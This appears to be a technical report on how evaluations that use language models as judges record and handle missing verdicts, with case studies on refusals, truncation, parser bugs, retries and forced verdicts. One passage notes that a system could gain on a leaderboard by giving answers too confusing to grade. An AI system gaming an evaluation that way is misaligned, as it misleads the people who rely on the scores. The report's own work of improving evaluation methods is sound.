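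Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the form of graph mode's answers, not to judges that never stopped. These answers make several claims at once and, according to the paper, are harder for judges to parse cleanly. The output limit is an unlikely cause, because each call allowed 40,000 tokens and the judge only had to return one line of JSON with a short explanation. It is less clear why a longer answer should make the judge's own short reply unreadable. Each call also had a 100-second timeout, which could explain some of the missing verdicts.

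A high rate of missing verdicts doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models made 52,500 judgments about whether answers were correct, and 5.8% were unreadable. For the smallest model, 23% were unreadable. Counting the unreadable judgments as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed a model's error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven. One reason may be that about half of the answers in the larger of the two samples were correct, so giving every unreadable judgment the same label would be right about half the time, which is probably not much less accurate than the smallest model's own judgments.

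### Comparing judges that skip different items

Missing verdicts also complicate comparisons between judges, because one judge may skip items that another answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues faced this problem when measuring how often judges gave the same verdict under two wordings of an instruction. On one task, judges had to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of these calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

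Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. If the researchers had counted refusals as malformed replies, Sonnet would have seemed to fail to follow the format 41.7% of the time. Among the calls it didn't refuse, the rate was 22.4%, which is still high.

The two failures also affect the consistency score differently. A malformed reply counts as a disagreement between the two wordings because the judge completed a response, while a refusal removes the pair from the calculation because it contains no judgment. If refusal counted as another verdict, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect consistency score.

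Removing refusals leaves each judge scored on a different set of items. The paper therefore recalculates the scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges answered under both wordings. No score moved by more than 0.008, so the different sets of items don't explain the differences between these judges. The paper also reports a punitive score that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

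Comparing judges on shared items is fair, but the results may not apply to the items left out. The shared set contains only items that the judge that refused most often answered, so on this task it may exclude the more sensitive medical questions.

A similar limit applies when one judge grades two chatbots, A and B. Keeping only the questions where both replies received a verdict ensures that the chatbots are compared on the same questions. But if the judge fails to reach a verdict on A's weaker replies, the comparison is still biased, because this drops the questions A answered poorly.

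In this experiment, changing the wording also sometimes changed whether the judge answered at all, so dropping refusals would hide part of the effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues wanted to measure. For Sonnet, they report that the share of matching verdicts could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. The range is 0.26 wide because 130 of the 500 pairs were undetermined, as the formula for missing verdicts predicts. They published this wide range rather than rely on an assumption that nobody could check.

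### Why accuracy needs coverage beside it

Teams often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. If they drop missing verdicts, a judge's score can rise when it fails to answer difficult items.

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 replies, of which 800 are clear cases and 200 are close calls. Judge X reaches a verdict on all of them and agrees with people on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the close calls, or 88% overall. Judge Y agrees with people at the same rates when it reaches a verdict, but it never reaches one on 150 of the close calls.

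| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a verdict (coverage) | 1,000 (100%) | 850 (85%) |
| Agreement where there is a verdict | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| Verdicts that agree with people, as a share of all replies | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Judge Y appears almost 5 points more accurate, although it is no better on any type of reply and leaves 150 of them unlabelled. Reporting 92.9% agreement at 85% coverage shows the trade-off. The last row of the table is useful when every reply needs a label. It may penalize Y too much if a person can grade the unlabelled replies, since no verdict could then be better than a wrong one.

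The same problem affects agreement between judges. Wang and colleagues found that their two judges agreed on 93.3% of the graph mode answers for which both verdicts were readable, but those were only 1,871 of 3,772 answers. Depending on what the missing verdicts would have been, agreement on the full set could be from 46% to 97%. Their overall kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.88, but it also leaves out the answers for which either verdict was unreadable, about 15% of the total.

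Coverage can also differ between the groups that a study compares. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in judges, measured how often two judges favoured the same reply on specific attributes, which it could do only where both judges gave a stable preference. Both did so in 18.7% of cases in the subset selected for subjectivity and in 26.1% of the remaining cases. The study reports these shares with its agreement results, so readers can see that the comparison leaves out most cases in both groups and a larger share of the subjective group.

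## What should a dataset record when the judge gave no verdict?

Higgins and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle a missing outcome based on why it is missing, which is possible only if someone recorded the reason. Some tools and datasets leave the label empty, while others fill in a value that users can't tell apart from a real verdict.

### Leaving the label empty

Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models, marks an item "unscored" if one of its built-in judges returns no readable grade. It gives the reason as `grader_failed` and stores the score as NaN ("not a number"), which it leaves out of its averages. It also keeps the judge's output so a person can find out what went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, part of Inspect's documentation, describes this rule as of September 2026.

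Inspect treats unreadable answers from the model under test differently from unreadable judge output. It marks them incorrect and keeps them in the denominator. This makes sense because following the format is part of the tested model's task, whereas a judge can fail for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) treat unfinished work the same way in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. They asked AI agents to write engineering simulations, and 83 of the 510 runs in one agent framework hit a token or time limit. They counted a run that submitted nothing as a failure, which is fair because the agents had to finish within those limits.

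A label such as "truncated" can leave unclear whether the judge ran out of tokens or the tested model's answer was incomplete. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) studied whether small models tell users that two documents contradict each other. A judge sorted 1,500 answers into five categories and called 181 of them "truncated", which the instructions define as too incomplete to rely on. In those cases the judge had finished and given a verdict, but the tested model's answer had broken off.

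Assefa and Cho handled the judge's own failures separately. They retried an unreadable judgment once. If it failed again, they left the answer out of one analysis and counted it in another as not disclosing the contradiction. The five categories add up to exactly 1,500, so either no judgment failed twice or one of the categories includes the failures without identifying them.

Phoenix, Arize's evaluation software, marks an unreadable reply `NOT_PARSABLE`. This label is clearly distinct from a verdict, but it covers both replies that exceeded the length limit and finished replies that fall outside the permitted choices. Users can tell the two apart only if they kept the log.

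If a dataset omits the judge's raw output, readers may be unable to tell why a verdict is missing, even when the gap is clearly marked. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give ten verdicts on each of 210 responses, but its output for 30 of them did not yield ten clean verdicts. The public dataset keeps those 30 rows with the judge's fields blank but omits the raw output. The paper acknowledges that the cause could be truncation, formatting or refusal.

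### Defaults that fill in a verdict

OpenAI's documentation for its hosted graders, as of August 2026, describes a riskier default. One type of grader asks a judge for a numerical score and assigns 0 to any output that isn't a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that ran out of tokens before giving a score would be recorded the same way as one that gave the answer the lowest score. Users can set the judge's token limit in the same configuration, so a limit too low for a reasoning model could fill a dataset with zeros.

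*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) uses a default that is harder to notice. Its judges read a product listing and decide whether a claim about the product is CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNKNOWN. UNKNOWN is a real verdict. For example, a judge can't confirm that a laptop stand weighs 1.2 kg if the listing never mentions weight. But the software also stores UNKNOWN when a judge's reply is unreadable or the call fails.

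Each product gets 21 votes, from seven models with three prompts each, and the majority decides. Suppose ten judges vote CORRECT, nine vote UNKNOWN and two calls fail. The failed calls count as UNKNOWN, so UNKNOWN wins by 11 votes to 10, although more judges chose CORRECT.

The researchers call this default conservative and say it slightly lowers each judge's measured accuracy compared with discarding the failures. But a failed call counts as correct whenever UNKNOWN is the right answer, as it is for 36.5% of the products, so a judge that failed on every call would score 36.5%. The researchers don't report how many of the 267,246 votes were failures, although they logged the unreadable replies and could count them.

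Scarinci and colleagues handled uncertainty more carefully elsewhere. They sent an item to a human expert when the model that generated the listings produced no usable label. When a person checking 400 labels was unsure about six, the researchers calculated the error rate three ways. It was 3.0% if the unsure cases counted as agreement or were left out, and 4.5% if they counted as errors.

A similar mistake is possible with SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Its judge marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" means that the tested model didn't give an answer, so using it for a failed judge call would attribute the judge's failure to the tested model.

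Readers also can't tell from the benchmark's name which parser produced a result. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a version that runs in Inspect, describes two parsers. By default, the judge submits its verdict through a tool call, while the original method searches the judge's text for a letter.

A neutral label can still count as a result when someone calculates a score. *SLMJury* records an unreadable reply as "Undefined" and leaves it out of the numerator of the judge's accuracy. If the item stays in the denominator, the effect is the same as marking the judge wrong.

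### When "incorrect" became "correct"

A parser can also change a verdict that the judge did give. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR.

The first run, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED and neither of the other two. The model's first answers to a set of trivia questions also appeared to be 100% accurate. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, "Venus".

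The parser had searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers fixed this by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. SLMJury's parser avoids the same error by ignoring "correct" when "in" comes immediately before it.

With the corrected parser, 82% of the model's first answers to a later set of questions were correct. The researchers had chosen most of these questions because the model could answer them.

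Aamir and Bin Adil had saved the models' answers, so they could fix the mistake by rerunning the judge, which took minutes, rather than regenerating the answers, which had taken hours. A team that also saves the judge's raw replies can run the new parser on those replies without rerunning the judge.

The researchers recommend checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values before trusting any label. This check worked here because the bug had removed a whole category of verdicts, but a bug that misread one INCORRECT verdict in ten would leave a believable distribution. To catch smaller errors, a team could test the parser before the first run on examples of every permitted verdict, an empty reply, and a reply that breaks off mid-sentence.

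### Does a missing verdict mean that the item is ambiguous?

Some teams might want to store "ambiguous" when a judge doesn't decide, because they assume the item has no clear answer. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) provides a useful test of this idea. Young and Moody sorted 6,675 mostly harmful requests by whether each asked for working code or for information. Five judges voted on each request, and three matching votes settled the label. If a judge's call kept failing, they stored ERROR for that vote and let the other judges decide. They labeled a request AMBIGUOUS if it had fewer than three matching votes.

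Only four requests were labeled AMBIGUOUS. With five votes and two options, one option always gets at least three votes, so a request can be AMBIGUOUS only if a vote is missing. In all four cases, the provider of one judge, gpt-oss-120b, had refused the request, and the other four judges split evenly. One request was for a video game that rewards violence, which two judges read as a request for code and two as a request for ideas.

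According to one passage in the paper, none of the four AMBIGUOUS requests involved a refusal, but the paper's vote counts contradict this. The provider refused 123 requests, and exactly 123 requests, including those four, had only four votes.

The judges disagreed on these four requests, but they also split three to two on 318 others where all five voted. Those 318 received an ordinary label, so the AMBIGUOUS label depended on a missing vote as well as on disagreement.

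The missing vote was itself a poor sign of ambiguity. On 109 of the 123 refused requests, the remaining four judges agreed unanimously.

An earlier version of the dataset, which used different judges, had 98 AMBIGUOUS requests. The new panel labeled all of them, 46 as code and 52 as information, which Young and Moody attribute to fewer failed calls. This shows that the AMBIGUOUS label depended heavily on whether the judges' calls succeeded. It doesn't prove that the requests were clear, since a bare majority was enough to assign a label.

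*Pinned and Still Unstable* reports a pilot in which about 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict. The researchers traced this to a bug in how the judge generated text, and almost all the failures disappeared when they forced the output into a fixed structure. They found no identifiable group of prompts where the failures were concentrated.

Even so, some items must have triggered the bug far more often than others. Most items kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, but only about 27% would have done so if every call had independently had a 24% chance of failing. Anyone who saw only the missing labels could have mistaken the items that failed often for ambiguous ones.

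These failures came from refusals and a software bug. Oscillation may be a better sign of ambiguity, since Davidson found that models reason for longer about closely matched posts. To test this, researchers could ask several people to rate items on which a judge oscillated and items it decided quickly. If people disagreed more about the first group, oscillation would be evidence of ambiguity. Until someone shows this, a dataset should record a missing verdict as "ambiguous" only if a person or judge chose that label.

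### The case for filling in a label

One advantage of recoding is that it produces complete data, which some analyses need. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* collected ten ratings per item from each judge, and its statistical model required at least three readable ratings. In one setting, the smallest judge met this requirement on only 79 of 150 items from one benchmark and 52 of 100 from another. Recoding would have kept all the items, but many of their ratings would have been guesses.

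Recoding also works well as a rule fixed in advance. If a team announces beforehand that every missing verdict will count as a fail, it can't choose whichever rule favours its own system after seeing the results.

Counting missing verdicts as fails also stops a system from gaining by being hard to grade. If a leaderboard drops them, a developer benefits whenever its system's worst answers are so long or confusing that the judge never reaches a verdict. DrugClaw's graph mode ranked first only when Wang and colleagues dropped missing verdicts, which shows how large the benefit could be, although nothing suggests that anyone tried to exploit this.

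The same rule is unfair when the system did nothing to cause the failure. If the judge's provider has an outage while grading one chatbot, that chatbot would lose points. The judge's refusals could also distort a comparison. Its safety filter might block a detailed, correct answer about computer security but accept a vague one, so the better answer would count as a fail.

When the judge gave no verdict, the stored label should stay empty, and any recoding should happen in the analysis. Recoding empty labels as fails takes one line of code, but it can't be reversed from the recoded column, where missing verdicts and real fails look the same. None of the arguments for recoding requires a team to overwrite the empty label. A team can announce its recoding rule in advance, use it for the leaderboard and still publish the original data.

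Many statistics programs skip empty labels when they calculate an average, as Inspect does, so users who don't decide how to handle missing verdicts will often drop them without realising it. The dataset should state its recommended rule for handling them where users will see it before they calculate anything.

### A sample record

The table shows how a dataset could store the pharmacy judge's failed call from the start of this report. All the values are invented.

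| Field | Value | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Item | pharmacy-0412 | Links all calls about the same reply |
| Judge | Model name and exact version | Providers update models |
| Prompt and parser | Prompt v3, parser v2 | Lets others repeat the extraction |
| Attempt | 1 | Keeps retries separate |
| Output limit | 4,096 tokens | Shows how much room the judge had |
| Tokens used | 4,096, including reasoning | Checks the stop signal |
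| Stop signal | `max_tokens` | Preserves what the provider reported |
| Raw output | Full text, ending "but the reply names no" | Lets others check the cause |
| Parser result | No verdict found | Separates parsing from the stop signal |
| Cause | Oscillation, according to a person who read the trace | Helps users choose a treatment |
| Label | Empty | Avoids inventing a verdict |
| Forced verdict | "No", from a later call | Keeps a different kind of measurement apart |
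| Human label | "Yes", from a pharmacist, with the date | Allows a comparison with the judge |

The stop signal and its cause need separate fields because the provider reports the signal, while the cause is an interpretation that someone may later revise. If the provider hides the judge's reasoning, the cause field should say "reached the limit, reason unknown".

Each call to a judge needs its own record, so that a successful retry doesn't erase the failure before it. Hamdi and colleagues used three judges to classify the mistakes in 249 failed agent runs. Their software made up to three attempts whenever a request failed or returned an invalid judgment, and kept one valid classification from each judge for each run. This gave them a complete set of 747 judgments, but the paper doesn't report how many needed a retry, and readers can't tell which runs the judges had trouble classifying.

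Retry rules can also differ between judges in the same study. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined how the judge's set-up affects results on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The researchers did not rerun GPT-4.1's unreadable replies, but they reran 14 prompts for Claude several days later. Their script for Gemini retried unreadable replies whenever it resumed after a stop. Because the paper discloses these differences, readers can tell that the judges' rates of missing verdicts aren't directly comparable.

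When several judges grade an item, the dataset should keep their individual votes as well as the final label. Young and Moody keep both, so users can apply a stricter rule, such as accepting only unanimous labels.

### What the documentation should report

Most users will never read individual records, so the documentation should give them:

- the number of judge calls and missing verdicts, broken down by cause, by judge and by the systems or conditions that the study compares;
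- each judge's version, output limit and reasoning setting, and the dates of the calls;
- the parser's rules, including what it does with a reply that contains two verdicts;
- what triggers a retry, how many attempts are allowed, and whether every judge has the same rule;
- how the main result treats missing verdicts, whether the team chose that rule before seeing the results, and what the result would be under other rules;
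- the number of items behind each figure, and how many the analysis lost because of missing verdicts;
- the source of any forced or human labels.

A dataset should record the date the judge ran, because even an exact model name may not identify which version ran. Three of Young and Moody's five judges ran on a service that can update its models without notice.

The breakdown matters because missing verdicts can cluster in particular models or conditions. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages in a conversation influence a judge's verdicts. Of 84,088 replies, 7.1% had no readable "yes" or "no", and two of the models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 68% of these. The failure rate also differed between the types of earlier message by more than chance would explain, so missing verdicts could have distorted the measured effect. *AMEL* repeated the analysis without Claude Opus 4.6 and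 found the same overall effect. It also recalculated the effect under extreme assumptions about every missing verdict.

The lower end of a reported range can easily be wrong. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdict after a rewrite. For Gemini-Flash, 153 of 735 comparisons lacked a readable verdict. The lower figure drops these comparisons, and the upper one counts them all as changes. According to the paper, the true rate must lie between the two, but it would fall below the lower figure if verdicts changed less often in the dropped comparisons than in the others.

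But if the judge had kept its verdict in all 153 missing comparisons, the true rate would be about a fifth below the paper's lower figure.

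## Can a judge be made to decide, and what does that cost?

Fine-tuning reduced missing verdicts for most of the judges that Khalifa and colleagues trained, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights. Most other remedies only change how a team calls the judge. Some make the judge more likely to finish its reasoning, while others cut the reasoning short or replace it, which can change the verdict it would have reached.

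### A higher output limit

Raising the token limit helps a judge that is still making progress. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested five small judges that compared two replies and could write up to 500 tokens. When a judge gave no readable verdict, they reran it with a limit of 1,500. This recovered a verdict in 95% of these cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which often reached the new limit without a conclusion.

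Raising the token limit may do little for a model that can't settle on an answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, doubled the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens for a reasoning model that was answering multiple-choice questions, not judging. The share of unreadable replies fell only from 15.9% to 14.0%, and which questions failed also changed. Accuracy rose by 0.21 percentage points at 1.72 times the cost. Only 8% of the replies that hit the limit were loops, while most showed indecision.

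A higher token limit adds no cost for calls that would have finished anyway, but it can be expensive when a judge loops. Suppose 95% of calls finish in an average of 500 tokens and the other 5% loop until they reach the limit. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens increases the average from about 680 tokens per call to about 2,110, which roughly triples the cost without producing any more verdicts.

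### Retrying

Suppose a single call about a borderline reply has a 20% chance of returning "pass", a 10% chance of returning "fail" and a 70% chance of returning no verdict. The table shows what the dataset would contain if the team retried until it got a verdict or ran out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Pass | Fail | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 44% | 22% | 34% |
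| 10 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 33% | 0% |

If each attempt has a 70% chance of ending without a verdict, three attempts still leave a 34% chance of no verdict (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With unlimited attempts, the team needs 3.3 calls on average and records "pass" two times in three. If the dataset keeps only the last attempt, readers can't tell that the judge usually failed to decide.

Retrying can also bias the recorded verdicts, because it selects the runs that finish quickly. Suppose that, without a limit, this judge would fail the reply 60% of the time and pass it 40% of the time, but that it takes longer to find the violation than to miss it. If half of the runs that would end in "pass" finish within the limit, but only a sixth of those that would end in "fail" do, a single call has the 20% chance of "pass" and 10% chance of "fail" given above. Retrying then records "pass" twice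 as often as "fail" for a reply that the judge would usually fail. A higher limit could correct this bias, but more retries can't.

The figures in the table depend on each attempt being independent of the last. If 24% of calls fail at random, three attempts leave 1.4% of items without a verdict, but if the same 24% of items fail every time, retrying recovers none of them. Real failures can fall between these extremes. In the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, failures were spread unevenly, and one item in one condition failed all ten times.

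Retries work best for outages and rate limits, which usually have nothing to do with the item.

### Changing the temperature

A higher temperature breaks many loops, as the AIME experiments showed, but it can also make verdicts less repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that GPT-4o-mini's verdict flip rate rose from 2.8% at temperature 0 to 13.3% at temperature 1, while GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 7.9% to 13.9%. In earlier work summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

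Raising the temperature doesn't always make a judge much less stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the instability of two Qwen3 judges' preferences at five temperatures. On the harder test set, the smaller judge's instability score was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, and the larger judge's score barely changed. This score may measure a different kind of inconsistency from the one that appears when the same prompt is run twice.

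Some reasoning models may need a temperature above 0. *SLMJury* ran its reasoning judges at 0.6 because, according to the paper, the models that always reason can't produce valid output under greedy decoding. A team that accepts more randomness can run each item several times and report how often the verdicts agree. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs for published leaderboards, even at temperature 0, which makes judging at least five times as expensive as a single run.

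### Requiring a fixed output format

A *schema* specifies which fields the judge's output must contain and which values each may take. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Krishna Chytanya Ayyagari of Google found that adding a schema almost eliminated missing verdicts.

In the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two models' replies to 80 prompts. Each judge received every pair in both orders, ten times per order, at temperature 0. The judges had to answer A, B or tie in ordinary text, with an output limit of 4,096 tokens. Gemini also had a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, the lowest it accepts, which Ayyagari chose to save time and money. About 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Haiku's.

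The failed replies had run past 4,096 tokens and lost the verdict at the end. Explanations for this prompt normally take a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari inferred from the length that Gemini had started repeating itself, a known problem at temperature 0. Ayyagari blames the tiny reasoning budget and thinks a normal one would probably fix the problem, but did not test this.

For the main study, Ayyagari required Gemini to return a JSON object with an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Claude judges had to supply the same fields through a tool call. Gemini's failures fell to nearly zero, and all four judges gave valid verdicts at least 99.8% of the time on every benchmark they completed. Gemini's reasoning budget was still only 128 tokens, so a larger budget can't explain the improvement. However, the main study used more prompts and models than the pilot, so the comparison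 is not perfectly controlled.

A schema worked surprisingly well against repetition. Interfaces can enforce a schema through *constrained decoding*, in which the software blocks any token that would break the format. This prevents the judge from writing "I prefer the first reply" in the verdict field. But the explanation field allows almost any text, including a sentence the judge has already written fifty times. The judge can close that field at any point but doesn't have to, so a looping judge would reach its limit before it got to the verdict.

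Ayyagari makes the same point and infers that the schema must also have made Gemini less likely to repeat itself, though it isn't clear how. Other models may respond differently, and Chen and Wang found more loops in structured text than in prose, so a team should test a schema on its own judge.

A schema may not control the reasoning before the final answer, either. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models that read legal documents, there were 17 responses in which Qwen used all 32,768 tokens on reasoning and never gave its labels. No tokens were reserved for the answer.

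### Forcing a verdict after a fixed budget

To leave room for the answer, the software running the judge can stop the reasoning at a set point and make the judge choose. With an open model, it can insert the marker that normally ends the reasoning, but this doesn't always work. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that sometimes kept correcting itself after the prompt for a final answer, until it ran out of tokens. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), the software instead adds the words "Final Answer" and the start of an answer box, then allows only ten more tokens. For a judge, it could add "Verdict:" and allow only one more word.

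Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They ran seven reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and cut the reasoning off at various points. They then compared forcing the original model to choose with giving the question and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning to Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option without writing anything.

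| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Accuracy, forced answer | Accuracy, Jev | Cost of forced answer, compared with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% | 5% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 22% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | 38% |
| 8,000 | 76.2% | 76.6% | 74% |
| No cut | 76.9% | – | 100% |

Forcing an answer at 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the averages include runs that finished within the budget and kept their own answers, which raises them. When Wang and colleagues looked only at runs they had cut off at 1,500 tokens, forced answers were right about 56% of the time and Jev's about 65%. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a judge, because its forced verdicts would also come from unfinished runs. Jev also did well without seeing any reasoning, so its answers partly reflect its own knowledge rather than the original model's reasoning.

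If a judge is oscillating, a forced verdict depends on where the trace is cut off. The pharmacy judge might output "yes" at 2,000 tokens and "no" at 2,200, which a single forced verdict would hide. To check for this, a team could force a verdict at several points in the same trace. Alternating verdicts are direct evidence of oscillation, but if they all agree, the judge had probably reached a stable answer and failed to stop.

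Wang and colleagues did something similar to save money. They simulated asking Jev for an answer every 500 tokens and stopping according to signals such as how confident and stable its choices were. This cut the estimated cost by 71% and accuracy by 0.6 points. The same checks could identify items on which a judge's verdict never becomes stable.

### Asking for a verdict without reasoning

A judge that writes only one word has little opportunity to loop. *SLMJury* tested this by having 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters decide whether another model's answer was correct, given a reference answer. In one condition, the judge had to reply with a single word and had a limit of 10 tokens. In the other, it had to reason before giving its verdict and had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Each judge made 64,824 judgments per condition. The table shows six of the 16 judges.

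| Judge | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | Readable, 10 tokens | Readable, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 87.2% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | – | 88.2% | – | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | – | 83.3% | – | 98.3% |

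The last two judges have no results at the 10-token limit because they always reason before answering. They used all 10 tokens on reasoning and never reached a verdict, so the researchers tested them only at the higher limit. A third model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, had the same problem.

The effect of reasoning depended on the task. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges that ran in both conditions were more accurate with 10 tokens than when they reasoned first. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one mathematics set fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it reasoned first. According to the paper, its errors were concentrated on partly correct solutions with the wrong final answer, because the judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion. The 10-token prompt told it to look only at the final answer.

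On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. A one-word verdict therefore suits tasks where the judge can compare an answer with a key, but is riskier where the judge has to interpret the text.

### Reading the verdict from the first token

Software can avoid generating a reply by comparing the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its first token. This always produces a verdict, even if the judge would have written something else. Villuri and colleagues measured how often judges would have done so when the prompt told them to answer with exactly one character. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini almost always started with a verdict, but the three Qwen3 judges, with their reasoning mode switched off, failed to do so on 12% to 49% of pairs in the harder of two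 benchmarks.

On those pairs, the first-token method mostly reflected the order of the replies. The researchers swapped the two replies, so a judge with a real preference should have switched letters. In 829 of 924 cases (90%), the first-token method picked the same position both times, and in all but two of these it picked the first. When the same judges wrote out their answers, they picked the same position both times in 47.5% of cases, which is still poor.

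A judge that starts with a verdict sometimes reverses it. On up to 5.5% of the pairs where the judge did lead with a verdict, the first token contradicted its eventual conclusion. Typically, the judge wrote one letter, explained its reasons and then concluded that the other reply was better.

In seven of ten tests, the choice of method changed the judge's accuracy by less than one point, because the judges were close to guessing on the undecided pairs with either method. A team that measures only accuracy could miss the problem. Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token and generating a full reply only when that token isn't a verdict, which would have avoided 85.5% of the generation in their tests. For pairwise comparisons, a team can also swap the two replies and discard any forced verdict that favours the same position both times.

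### A judge that never writes

Some newer judges never generate text. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that PayPal built to sort about 148,000 records of AI coding sessions. It labels each session by whether it involved coding, whether it was in the company's own engineering field, and which of eight kinds of work it was.

The judge runs a short summary of the session through a language model once, and a small trained component then scores the permitted answers. Because the judge writes no reasoning or reply, it can't get stuck in a reasoning loop or return an answer that can't be parsed. The smaller version took about three minutes and $0.06 of computing to judge 1,000 sessions, while a leading language model cost about $6.30.

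On 200 test sessions, the two versions agreed with that model's labels 83–85% of the time on the first question, 91–92.5% on the second and 68–69.5% on the third. Excluding the test sessions that overlapped with the training data lowered agreement by 1.5 to 3.8 points.

The judge always picks an answer, even when none fits. The third question has eight categories and no "other" option, but in a sample of 500 sessions, 36.4% fit none of the eight according to a fresh set of labels. Those sessions would still each get one of the eight labels, so the problem would not show up as blanks in the dataset.

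Probabilities can warn a team that an answer may be wrong. Weng and colleagues also built a larger model that reads the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. On 7,371 questions, it gave one answer a probability of at least 90% in 42.3% of cases and was wrong in 1.9% of those. A team could accept only such answers and send the rest to a person. The error rate may be higher on other questions, because up to 31% of these resembled the training data. On 111 hard questions, this model scored 79.3%, while two models that generate text scored 96.4%.

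### How much reasoning improves a judge

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares small Qwen3 judges with reasoning on and off. The judges had to pick the better of two replies. The table gives the accuracy of the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters. The last column shows its accuracy with reasoning off and a detailed rubric for each type of task.

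| Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. It also made the judge more consistent when the researchers swapped the replies or added irrelevant information. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained almost nothing on difficult chat or safety tasks.

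These results seem to conflict with *SLMJury*, where reasoning often made mathematics judges worse. The results probably differ because SLMJury's judges had a reference answer, while Jayarao and colleagues' judges had to work out for themselves which reply was right.

Removing reasoning therefore does the most harm on difficult comparisons, where models also tend to reason longest. For safety, however, a detailed rubric helped more than reasoning did, because deciding whether a reply follows a policy depends on knowing exactly what the policy requires. The pharmacy judge has this kind of task, so a clearer rule about doses might improve its verdicts and shorten its reasoning.

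### Asking a second judge

When a judge reaches no verdict on an item, a team can send it to another model, but judges apply different standards. When Ayyagari's four judges scored the same answers on a scale of 1 to 10, their averages ranged from 7.6 to 9.6. On another benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 18% of model pairs in opposite orders. Some of the answers they judged were cut off, which may have affected this result.

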